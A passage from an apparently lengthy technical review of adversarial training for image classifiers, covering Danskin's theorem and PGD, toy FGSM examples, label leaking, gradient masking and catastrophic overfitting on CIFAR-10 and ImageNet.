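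Linear models are the exception. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) gives a formula for the exact maximum loss that covers both regression and classification. The adversary only has to compare pushing the model's output up or down as far as the budget allows. With squared error, the gradient's sign gives the right direction unless the prediction is already perfect. The gradient is then zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged, even though a push in either direction would increase the error.

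### How well the theorem covers PGD training

Mądry and colleagues cited Danskin's theorem to justify training on PGD examples but admitted that two of its assumptions do not hold. First, ReLUs and max-pooling units (which output the largest of several values) create kinks in the loss, so it is not continuously differentiable. Second, the theorem concerns the global maximum of the loss, but PGD finds local maxima.

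On the first point, they noted that the kinks have measure zero, so training should never land exactly on one. On the second, they proposed applying the theorem to a smaller set of perturbations, where PGD's local maximum is also the global maximum. A gradient step then lowers the worst loss over that smaller set.

The second answer is less reassuring than it might seem, because the smaller set could contain just one perturbation. The argument would then support training on the output of any attack, including FGSM, but it would guarantee progress only against the example the attack found. Experiments give better support for PGD. Its final losses clustered tightly over many restarts, and the loss on PGD examples fell steadily throughout training.

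*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a more general theorem that allows some kinds of kink but still requires at least one true maximiser. In the paper's example of what can go wrong without one, a single ReLU with weight θ receives an input of 0 and should output 0. The adversary may change the input to any x′ between −1 and 1, and the loss is $\max(\theta x', 0)^2$.

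At θ = 1, the worst input is x′ = 1, with a loss of 1. But FGSM starts at x′ = 0, where the loss is flat, and stays there because the sign of a zero gradient is zero. The loss and its gradient with respect to θ are both 0 at that point, so training never changes θ. PGD also stays at x′ = 0 if it starts there. If it starts at a random point instead, it reaches the true maximum about half the time, when that point is positive, and training can then reduce θ.

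*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply when PGD solves the inner problem inexactly, but says that the training method seems to work, at least against the kind of perturbation it used. *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* (2025), which trains forecasting models to cope with missing data, acknowledges the same limitation and uses the method anyway.

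### When several perturbations are equally damaging

Even finding an exact maximiser of the loss may not ensure that a training step lowers the worst-case loss φ. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary stating that if δ is any maximiser, unique or not, and the gradient g of the loss with respect to the parameters at δ is not zero, then a small step along −g lowers φ. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step raises φ at any learning rate.

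The error in the proof is to conclude that φ falls along −g because it rises along +g. This holds for a differentiable function, but a function with a kink can rise in both directions. When there are several maximisers, Danskin's formula takes the largest rate of change over all of them, so φ can rise even if a step reduces the loss at one maximiser, because the same step may increase it at another.

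*Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, a lecture by Cevher (2023), one of the paper's co-authors, gives a one-line version. The loss is θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is a maximiser because the loss is always 0. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1 with respect to θ, so a descent step makes θ negative and raises the worst-case loss.

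One could object that θ = 0 is already the best parameter value, so every step from there must raise the loss. With two parameters, u and v, the same failure can occur where improvement is possible. Take the loss

$$L = v + (0.5 + 1.5\delta)\,u, \qquad -1 \le \delta \le 1 .$$

At δ = 1 the loss is v + 2u, with gradient (2, 1) with respect to (u, v). At δ = −1 it is v − u, with gradient (−1, 1). The worst-case loss is the larger of the two, and both are 0 at u = v = 0. A step of size η against the first gradient goes to u = −2η, v = −η. This lowers the loss at δ = 1 to −5η but raises the loss at δ = −1 to η, so the worst-case loss rises to η. A step against the second gradient also raises the worst-case loss to η. Lowering v alone by η would have reduced both losses by η.

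Latorre and colleagues proposed a repair called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). It computes several adversarial examples for the same inputs and looks for the shortest weighted average of their gradients. Here, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 give (0, 1), so DDi lowers v and leaves u unchanged, as it should. If the shortest average is not zero, stepping against it lowers the loss at every tied perturbation.

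On CIFAR-10, DDi improved robustness faster than PGD training in the early stages and was more stable. But Latorre and colleagues got this result using smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales a network's internal values. Ordinary PGD training still did better on the more common networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and they wrote that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher likewise told students that the lack of a guaranteed descent direction does not seem to matter in practice.

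Part of the explanation may be that a step can raise the worst-case loss and still be useful. In the two-parameter example, each step uses the gradient at one exact maximiser. The first step goes against (2, 1) and raises the worst-case loss from 0 to η. The worst perturbation is then δ = −1, so the next two steps go against (−1, 1). They take the parameters to u = −η, v = −2η and then to u = 0, v = −3η, where the worst-case loss is −3η.

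*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states a version of Danskin's theorem for convex problems, under which the gradient at any one maximiser is a subgradient of the worst-case loss. A small enough step against a subgradient brings the parameters closer to the best solution, even if the loss rises temporarily. Feng and Paudice use this fact to analyse adversarial logistic regression, where the worst-case loss is convex. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the argument only suggests why ties between maximisers might do little harm in training one.

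Near ties for the highest loss, at least, appear to be common. Mądry and colleagues found that the local maxima PGD reached from different starting points had similar losses but were about as far apart as random points in the box. In the seminar talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher also showed that perturbations optimised from different starting points remain distinct. So the tight clustering of losses is good evidence that PGD comes near the highest loss, but it is also a reason to doubt that the maximiser is unique. PGD training picks a new random starting point each time it processes an image, so over many passes it can train on several of these maxima.

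DDi has also produced false robustness. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tested it on a film-review classifier under a word-substitution attack. Accuracy was about 20% with ordinary training and 61% with DDi. The DDi model was extremely confident in its outputs, which disrupted the attack's search, and accuracy fell to 23% when the experimenters rescaled the outputs. They traced the overconfidence to DDi's rescaling of every gradient to the same length. Raising the number of PGD steps per training example from three to seven improved the inner search and made the model more robust, although it appeared less so. Accuracy with rescaled outputs rose from 23% to 31%, while accuracy without rescaling fell from 61% to 40%.

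### FGSM training with one parameter

A model with one parameter is enough to separate the effect of a poor maximum from the effect of ignoring the response. Let a be the parameter, let the perturbation δ of a single input coordinate range from −1 to 1, and let the loss be

$$L(a, \delta) = 1 + a\delta - 0.6\,\delta^3 .$$

The slope of the loss at δ = 0 is a, so FGSM sets δ to the sign of a. The cubic term has zero slope at that point and affects the loss only away from it. Training can adjust a but cannot remove the cubic term.

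With a = 0, the perturbation δ = −1 gives a loss of 1.6, and raising a lowers this loss to 1.6 − a. But for a between 0 and 1.8, the loss has a second peak at $\delta = \sqrt{a/1.8}$, where the slope a − 1.8δ² is zero, and this peak rises with a. The two peaks are equally high at a = 0.45, where the loss is 1.6 − 0.45 = 1.15 at δ = −1 and 1 + 0.225 − 0.075 = 1.15 at δ = 0.5. This is the lowest worst-case loss possible for any value of a.

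If training holds the perturbation fixed, the gradient with respect to a is δ. If the attack finds the exact maximum, it returns δ = −1 when a is below 0.45, so gradient descent raises a, and it returns a positive δ when a is above 0.45, so gradient descent lowers a. With a learning rate of 0.01, a ends up moving between about 0.445 and 0.46, and a shrinking learning rate brings it to 0.45. Training thus finds the robust solution without differentiating through the attack.

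The adversary responds to the parameter during this process, but its response makes almost no difference to the loss. When a rises from 0.8 to 0.81, the worst perturbation moves from 0.6667 to 0.6708. At a = 0.81, the loss is 1.36222 at the old perturbation and 1.36224 at the new one, so the adversary gains only 0.00002 by moving. The change in a itself raised the loss by about 0.0067.

This depends on taking small steps. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2023) proves that if a model and an adversary take turns giving their best response to each other's last move, they may never settle, even when the model is a linear classifier. The same can happen here if a is limited to the range from 0 to 1. The best response to δ = −1 is a = 1, and the adversary then moves to δ = 0.745. The best response to that is a = 0, and the cycle begins again.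 Each player solves its own problem exactly, but the model's large changes are optimal only if the perturbation stays where it is.

If FGSM replaces the exact maximum, then for any positive a, FGSM returns δ = 1, the reported loss is 0.4 + a, and gradient descent lowers a. The table shows a run that starts near a = 1 with a learning rate of 0.01.

| a | FGSM perturbation | Reported loss | True worst-case loss |
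|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 0.405 | 1.595 |
| −0.005 | −1 | 1.605 | 1.605 |

At first the model becomes more robust, because lowering a also reduces the higher peak. Once a falls below 0.45, the reported loss keeps falling while the true worst-case loss rises. When a drops below zero, FGSM switches to δ = −1, the reported loss jumps from about 0.4 to about 1.6, and gradient descent raises a again. From then on, a moves back and forth across zero, and the true worst-case loss stays near 1.6.

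Between a = 0 and a = 0.45, FGSM is close to the worst possible attack. The unperturbed loss is 1, and at a = 0.2 the FGSM perturbation reduces it to 0.6, the lowest loss that any permitted perturbation gives. The most damaging perturbation is at the opposite end of the permitted range.

In this range, gradient descent uses the correct slope of the reported loss, 0.4 + a. That slope is 1, so gradient descent lowers a. But the true worst-case loss is 1.6 − a, which has a slope of −1, so lowering a increases it. A developer who saved the model with the lowest reported loss would keep one with a just above zero, whose reported loss is about 0.4, and reject the robust solution, whose reported loss is 0.85.

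The results of PGD training here depend on whether the attack finds the higher peak. If the attack starts from δ = 0, it reaches the positive peak whenever a is positive, and training drives a towards zero, much as FGSM training does. If it starts from one random point each time and takes small steps, it sometimes reaches the positive peak and sometimes δ = −1. The updates to a then cancel on average at about a = 0.31, where the true worst-case loss is 1.29. Using two random starts per training step and keeping whichever gives the higher loss is enough to bring a to 0.45.

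### Anticipating a weak attack

Would FGSM training succeed if gradient descent could account for how the attack responds to changes in the model? The sign function prevents this, but a smooth substitute allows it. One such attack returns δ = tanh(a/0.1), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. This attack nearly matches FGSM when a is more than about 0.2 from zero, but its derivative with respect to a is not zero.

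The total derivative of the reported loss is now

$$\frac{dF}{da} = \delta + (a - 1.8\,\delta^2)\cdot 10\,(1 - \delta^2).$$

The first part is the direct term and the second is the response term. Starting from a = 1 with a learning rate of 0.01, training settles at a = 0.204, where δ is 0.967. At that point the direct term, 0.967, pushes a down, and the response term, −0.967, pushes it up by the same amount.

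| Attack used in training | Response included? | Final a | Reported loss | True worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maximum | No | 0.45 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| FGSM | No | Alternates around 0 | 0.4 and 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Smooth FGSM | No | 0 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Smooth FGSM | Yes | 0.204 | 0.66 | 1.40 |

The response term rewards the model for weakening the attack. It pushes a up because a larger a brings δ closer to 1, where this attack does the least damage. Including the term reduces the true worst-case loss from 1.60 to 1.40, but only because a larger a happens to be closer to the robust solution. The reported loss falls further, from 1.00 to 0.66, so the gap between the two losses widens from 0.60 to 0.74.

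A closer imitation of FGSM gives a worse result. With tanh(a/0.01), the lowest reported loss is 0.44, at a = 0.033, where the true worst-case loss is 1.57. The result also depends on the starting point. With tanh(a/0.1) and small steps, a run that starts below about a = 0.011 ends at a = 0 instead, where the attack leaves the input unchanged and the reported loss is 1.

In this example, training fails mainly because the attack doesn't find the true maximum. Finding it solves the problem without differentiating through the attack, while differentiating through a weak attack does not. Anticipation matters most when the attack is far from the maximum. It can then give training another way to lower the reported loss without making the model robust.

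An example with one parameter shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. The cubic term was chosen to make the slope at the unperturbed input misleading, and the model could not remove it. A real network has millions of parameters and trains on many images at once, so a change that weakens the attack on one image may strengthen it on another. Finding out which effect dominates requires experiments with differentiable attacks on real networks.

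## What did models trained on single-step attacks learn instead of robustness?

Networks trained on FGSM and its close relatives mostly became hard to attack with a single gradient step while staying vulnerable to other attacks. Some also learned to identify the correct label from the perturbation. Both findings grew out of a 2016 attempt to make adversarial training work on large photographs.

### Adversarial training on ImageNet

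In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Earlier researchers had tried it mainly on small images such as MNIST digits. They trained the Inception v3 network, and in each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions computed using the current network. They also drew a new ε for every image, between 0 and 16 on the 255-point pixel scale, because a network trained with one fixed ε became robust only to that ε.

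For their main results they used a variant of FGSM. Ordinary FGSM raises the loss on the correct label. The least-likely-class attack instead lowers the loss on $y_{LL}$, the class that the network considers least probable for the image:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})).$$

They then tested the network with the same attack, with the same attack repeated in small steps, and with FGSM repeated in small steps. The repeated attacks took 20 steps at ε = 16, changing each pixel by 1 per step. The table gives the share of images for which the network ranked the right class first.

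| Attack | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-likely-class, one step | Standard | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Least-likely-class, one step | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Least-likely-class, repeated | Standard | 78.3% | 23.3% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Least-likely-class, repeated | Adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| FGSM, repeated | Standard | 78.3% | 31.4% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
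| FGSM, repeated | Adversarial | 77.4% | 30.0% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

At ε = 16, adversarial training raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9%, but under the repeated version of that attack only from 0.7% to 1.5%. Against repeated FGSM, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the standard one.

The adversarially trained network was more accurate against the single-step attack at ε = 8 than at ε = 2, although every perturbation allowed at ε = 2 is also allowed at ε = 8. True worst-case accuracy can't rise as ε grows, so the attack must have missed perturbations that a smaller step would have found.

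Kurakin and colleagues reported that single-step training gave no resistance to iterative attacks. They also tried training on iterative examples, got no benefit, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. They saw some reason for optimism in how poorly iterative examples transferred between networks. Of the FGSM examples that fooled one standard Inception v3 at ε = 16, 56% also fooled a second copy trained from different initial weights, compared with 46% for repeated FGSM and only 13% for the repeated least-likely-class attack. They took this as indirect robustness, because an attacker without access to the network would have trouble using the attacks that broke it.

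### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues preferred the least-likely-class attack partly because ordinary FGSM had given a strange result. A network trained on FGSM examples classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 88.7% of FGSM images at ε = 8. The attack is meant to cause errors, but it must have corrected at least 6,050 of the network's errors on the 50,000 test images, more than half of the total.

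FGSM uses the correct label y to compute the loss gradient, so a different y would generally give a different pattern of +ε and −ε for the same image. If these patterns differ between classes in a regular way, a network can learn to recognise them and infer the label from the perturbation. "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" calls this effect label leaking. Under its definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies the adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding one made without it.

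If this explanation is right, the effect should disappear when the attack doesn't use the true label. It did for a model both trained and tested with the least-likely-class attack. The model's accuracy at ε = 8 was 73.4%, below its 77.3% on clean images. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" reports that the MNIST network from Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 experiment had also leaked labels, at most 79 on the 10,000 test digits. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused many more errors than that, which kept accuracy under attack below clean accuracy.

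Another comparison in the same study suggests how much the true label can matter. Training on FGSM examples made with the true label gave 85.3% accuracy on ordinary FGSM examples at ε = 8. Using the network's predicted label instead gave only 40.9%, compared with 37.9% without adversarial training. The two versions of FGSM produce the same perturbation for any image that the current network classifies correctly, so the difference must start with the images it gets wrong.

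Mądry and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM alone, with a budget of 8. Their wide network scored 90.3% on clean images, 95.1% on FGSM images and 0.0% under PGD. A narrower network scored 87.4%, 90.9% and 0.0% on the same tests. They called this label leaking and described it as overfitting to the very restricted set of examples that FGSM produces.

Wang and Zhang (2018) reported the most extreme case in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*. Their FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 55.2% of clean images and 99.1% of FGSM images correctly, and it again scored 0.0% against a seven-step attack. It is hard to explain why the network did so much better on attacked images than on clean ones unless the perturbation revealed the correct label.

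### Leaking without the label

Training on the least-likely-class attack doesn't reliably prevent the effect. Wang and Zhang trained a second network with that attack, and it scored 92.6% on clean images, 97.9% on FGSM images and 0.0% against a seven-step attack. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, had found much the same with a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network, which scored 92.3% on clean images and 95.2% on FGSM images at ε = 16, but only 9.2% against repeated FGSM at ε = 4.

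These networks had never trained on perturbations computed from the true label, so they had no direct opportunity to learn what they look like. Na and colleagues proposed a different explanation. They compared the input gradient at each clean image with the gradient at its FGSM version, for different values of ε. In a 20-layer network trained the same way, the correlation between the two fell quickly and became slightly negative for ε between about 1 and 3. Once the correlation is negative, moving further in the original direction tends to lower the loss, so the attack helps the network whether or not it recognises anything in the perturbation.

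A short calculation shows that something like this must happen whenever an FGSM step fails to raise the loss. Let g be the input gradient at x, and follow the loss along the line from x to the FGSM example:

$$f(t) = L(\theta,\, x + t\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\, y), \qquad 0 \le t \le \varepsilon .$$

The slope at the start is $f'(0) = \|g\|_1$, which is positive unless the gradient is exactly zero, so the loss always begins by rising. If the loss at the end of the step is no higher than at the start, it must rise and then come back down. The most damaging point on the line then lies somewhere before the end, and FGSM steps over it. If the loss has a second derivative along the line, Taylor's theorem also gives a point on the way where

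$$f''(t) \le -\frac{2\,\|g\|_1}{\varepsilon}.$$

For FGSM to lower the loss on an image, the loss has to bend, and it has to bend more sharply when the slope at the image is steeper or the budget is smaller. So even if a network uses the perturbation to identify the label, the straight-line approximation behind FGSM has also failed for every image on which the attack lowers the loss. The approximation can also be badly wrong without the attack ever improving the network's accuracy.

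Na and colleagues argued that this differs from gradient masking because the network still exposes its gradient and only distorts it along the direction of the attack. It does count as masking under the wider definition, which includes gradients that mislead an attacker.

### The robust and the degenerate minimum

Tramèr and colleagues, who included Kurakin and Goodfellow, explained the ImageNet result. They started from the objective that single-step training minimises, the average loss on the examples that the attack produces. They pointed out that this objective has at least two very different kinds of global minimum if the network is flexible enough.

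At the robust minimum, the single-step attack comes close to the worst perturbation, and even that perturbation does almost no harm:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\approx\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; 0 .$$

At the degenerate minimum, the loss on the attack's examples is just as low, but much worse perturbations exist within the budget:

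$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) .$$

The training loss depends only on the left-hand side, so it does not favor either minimum. The one-pixel model described earlier, with a tiny dip in its loss, is an example of the degenerate kind. Tramèr and colleagues compared this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective through behavior its designer did not intend.

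This kind of minimum can exist because the parameters affect both the network's outputs and the strength of the attack. Training could plausibly reach it even though gradient descent doesn't account for how an update will change the attack. Training on both clean images and their single-step adversarial versions lowers the loss at the image and at the end of the step, but nothing in the objective directly restrains the loss in between or in other directions. If the loss stays steep at the image, lowering it at both ends bends the loss surface, which makes the next perturbation less reliable.

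*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) reports measurements that fit this account, taken from a wide network as it trained on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10. After 4,000 updates, FGSM and PGD produced similar average losses at ε = 8, so FGSM was still a reasonable substitute for a thorough search. After 60,000 updates, PGD produced a far higher average loss than FGSM. By the end of training, the loss no longer rose steadily as the FGSM perturbation grew. In a network trained with PGD, the two attacks produced similar losses throughout, and the loss rose steadily with the size of the FGSM perturbation.

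### Measurements on the ImageNet network

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether the adversarially trained Inception v3 from the 2016 study had reached the degenerate minimum. They compared the least-likely-class attack with an iterative attack on 1,000 random test images and obtained the following averages.

| Measurement | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step attack's loss, as a share of the best loss found | 19% | 7% |
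| Cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Size (norm) of the input gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

A higher share in the first row means a better attack. The shares are measured against the best loss the iterative attack found, not the true maximum, so the real shares may be lower. A share of 19% on the standard network still came with an error rate of 69.6%, because the loss can keep growing long after an image is misclassified. The fall from 19% to 7% is the important result. In a second network, Inception ResNet v2, the share fell from 17% to 8%.

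Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for unrelated ones. If both attacks changed every pixel value by the full ε, a similarity of 0.13 would mean that their changes had the same sign for about 56.5% of the values. A similarity of 0.02 would mean 51%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Adversarial training made the average gradient larger, as the last row shows, yet a single step along the gradient had less effect. This rules out the explanation that training simply flattened the loss around each image, which would also have weakened single-step attacks but might have made the network really more robust.

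Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images, varying each image along the network's own signed gradient and along a signed gradient from another Inception network. Close to the image, the loss surface was sharply curved, and the local slope was a poor guide to where the loss was high.

### An attack that starts with a random step

If the distortion is concentrated near the original image, an attacker can try moving away before measuring the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues did this by adding a random sign to every pixel first:

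$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(z), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)),$$

where each entry of z is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The two steps together change no pixel by more than ε, and the attack still computes only one gradient. On ImageNet, they used the least-likely-class version of the second step, a budget of 16/256 and α = ε/2. The table gives the share of images misclassified.

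| Attack | Standard Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.8% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 21.4% |
| Random half-step, then gradient half-step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient half-steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 41.6% |
| Strongest transfer attack tried | 51.2% | 40.8% | 34.5% |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 made only 4.6 percentage points more errors under the attack used in training than on clean images. When the attacker first took a random step, using half the perturbation budget, the increase over clean images was 42.8 points.

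The random-start attack can also be compared with one that takes two gradient half-steps. Both finish with a half-step along a freshly computed gradient, but the first half-step uses random signs in one and follows the gradient at the original image in the other. Following the gradient requires an extra gradient computation and should be more effective. On the standard network it was, with 86.3% errors against 80.0% for the random start. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, however, the random first half-step produced an error rate 6.5 points higher than the gradient half-step did.

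For the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, however, two gradient steps still did better than the random start. Its gradient at the image was a poor guide, but apparently no worse than random noise.

The transfer results made the 2016 study much less reassuring. Iterative examples may transfer poorly, but an attacker can transfer single-step ones instead. The adversarially trained Inception v3 had an error rate of 26.6% on single-step perturbations computed from its own gradient, but between 35% and 36.5% on those computed from any of four other networks. The strongest of 20 transfer attacks raised the error rate to 40.8%. The 2014 MNIST experiment had shown the same kind of gap, but it was smaller and easier to overlook.

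Masking also varied widely between images. For 500 correctly classified images, Tramèr and colleagues looked for up to 100 perturbations at right angles to one another, all partly aligned with the signed gradient, that each fooled the network. With ε of 10 or more, they found none for about 80% of the images, but at least 90 for most of the rest. The 80% can't all have been robust, because at ε = 16 the random-step attack fooled the network on more than half of the images that it classified correctly when clean. Even if those included all of the other 20%, roughly a third of all correctly classified images must have had adversarial examples that the gradient did not help to find.

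A random start doesn't expose every degenerate network, though. Mądry and colleagues' wide FGSM-trained network had 95.0% accuracy against FGSM with a random start, almost the same as against ordinary FGSM, but 0.0% against PGD. Wang and Zhang found that adding a random start to FGSM lowered their network's accuracy only from 99.1% to 68.6%, although the network had no robustness to a seven-step attack. In these networks, the distortion may extend well beyond the image's immediate surroundings, or the network may still be inferring the label from the gradient step that follows the random start.

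### Leaking, overfitting or masking?

Any network that resists FGSM but fails under PGD satisfies the degenerate inequality, whatever the reason. One possible reason is label leaking, where the network infers the correct label from the perturbation. Another is overfitting to FGSM, in which case the attack would still produce perturbations strong enough to fool other networks, but the trained network would have learned to resist them. A third is gradient masking, where the perturbations themselves become weak.

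Tramèr and colleagues argued that adversarial training had led to gradient masking, because single-step perturbations computed on the trained model were less effective against other networks. An undefended Inception ResNet v2 had an error rate of 38.0% on perturbations computed on a standard Inception v3, but 30.8% on those computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3. It had never trained on adversarial examples, so adaptation to them could not explain the lower error. Na and colleagues found a similar difference on CIFAR-10, where an undefended network kept 16.2% accuracy against FGSM perturbations from another undefended network and 31.6% against those from an adversarially trained one.

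This evidence is weaker than it looks, because perturbations from truly robust networks also transfer poorly to other networks. The table shows how accurately Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 networks classified images perturbed using independently trained networks of the same design.

| Network that supplied the gradient | Target | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 7-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
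| Standard | Standard | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| FGSM-trained | Standard | 75.8% | 51.3% |
| PGD-trained | Standard | 80.6% | 79.7% |
| FGSM-trained | FGSM-trained | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| PGD-trained | PGD-trained | 67.0% | 64.2% |

FGSM perturbations computed on the PGD-trained network did even less damage to a standard network than those computed on the FGSM-trained one. This doesn't show that the PGD-trained network was masking its gradient, because its gradients may point towards changes that affect a standard network less.

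The difference between the two columns is much better evidence. When the attacker takes seven steps instead of one on the PGD-trained network, accuracy on the standard network hardly changes. Taking seven steps on the FGSM-trained network lowers the standard network's accuracy by 24.5 points, and lowers the accuracy of another FGSM-trained network from 92.2% to zero. So the two FGSM-trained networks shared damaging perturbations, which the attacker could find by following one network's gradients away from the original image, but not by using only the gradient at the image itself. Overfitting to strong FGSM perturbations would not explain this, because the single-step perturbations were also weak against the standard network.

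To separate masking from label leaking, Tramèr and colleagues trained several MNIST networks on FGSM using the network's predicted label instead of the true one. The single-step attack still became weaker. On one convolutional network, the attack's share of the best loss found fell from 25% to 0%. That network misclassified 3.7% of digits under FGSM, 17.1% when a random step came first, and 29.3% under a transfer attack. The attack weakened less on a fully connected network, whose loss was closer to linear to begin with, and its share fell from 49% to 16%.

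Using the predicted label prevents label leaking as Kurakin and colleagues defined it, because the attack doesn't use the true label. But the perturbation can still carry the network's own prediction, which for these MNIST networks is correct on roughly 99% of clean digits. A network that could recover its prediction from the perturbation would keep almost all of its clean accuracy under FGSM, however badly the perturbation distorted the digit. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) calls this self-fitting and proposes that a network can embed information about itself in the perturbation and classify by that information instead of the image.

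A recent study suggests that a network can both mask its gradients and use the perturbation to identify an image's class. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the perturbations to the trigger in a backdoor attack, a pattern planted in the training data to make a network give a chosen answer whenever it appears. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on single-step examples with a random start and a budget of 16/255. They report that, in networks that had lost their robustness to PGD, the perturbations contained a pattern common to all images of a class, which the network used to classify them.

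The pattern must be faint, because Zhao and colleagues found that perturbations for different classes were clearly distinct in a network that was still training normally, but overlapped almost completely after robustness had collapsed. But the pattern seems to matter. When they added a term to the training objective based on the distance between each perturbation and the running average for its class, the network finished with 34.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD instead of 0.0%, and 44.2% under FGSM instead of 76.6%.

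## Why does robustness to stronger attacks collapse suddenly during training?

Networks trained with FGSM are often fairly robust to PGD for the first ten or twenty epochs. Many then lose nearly all of that robustness within a single epoch, while their accuracy under FGSM rises sharply.

The collapse is puzzling because the sign function's zero derivative gives gradient descent no slope to follow towards parameters that weaken the attack. It can still happen if ordinary updates, which lower the loss on the current adversarial examples, move the parameters to where the attack is weak as a side effect, and the training loss then fails to push them back out. Most of the proposed explanations concern what moves the parameters there, while the most detailed recent measurements concern the loss's failure to push them back.

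### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, called the collapse catastrophic overfitting. They wanted to show that single-step training can work, and they saw the collapse in the versions that failed. They trained an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with a budget of 8/255, then attacked it with 50-step PGD from ten random starting points.

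| Where the training attack starts | Step size | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | PGD accuracy with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 38.86% |
| A random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | – |
| A random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | – |
| A random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 40.38% |

The last column shows that the two failed networks had been robust earlier. Wong and colleagues checked a single batch of training images with five-step PGD and stopped training as soon as accuracy on that batch suddenly fell. At about the same time, *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) reported much the same failure on MNIST, without using the name. Its measure of attack strength rose early in single-step training and then dropped quickly.

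"Overfitting" is a slightly misleading word here, because PGD accuracy falls to zero on the training images as well as on new ones. The network overfits to the attack used in training. PGD training has a different, slower problem called robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) reports a 200-epoch run in which robustness on test images peaked at epoch 108 and then declined gradually, while robustness on training images kept improving.

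Wong and colleagues blamed a lack of variety in the training examples. FGSM from the original image changes each pixel by only −ε, 0 or +ε, so a network could learn to resist only those changes. The failure with a step of 16/255 fits this explanation, since a step that long pushes every pixel to the edge of its range. They also found that PGD perturbations against collapsed networks tended to lie further inside the budget than those against robust ones, which fits the same explanation.

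### Loss of local linearity

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested the variety explanation. They ran PGD training but moved every finished perturbation to a corner of the permitted box, so the network never trained on in-between values. If missing those values caused the collapse, this network should have collapsed too, but it reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. In-between values therefore do not seem to be what protects a network.

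Their own explanation uses a measure they call gradient alignment, which is the average cosine similarity between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget. If it equals 1, the loss is linear throughout that budget and FGSM finds the maximum. In their FGSM run on CIFAR-10, the collapse came at about epoch 23. Within about one epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, and gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05. Until then, FGSM had been an adequate substitute for PGD, since the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM.

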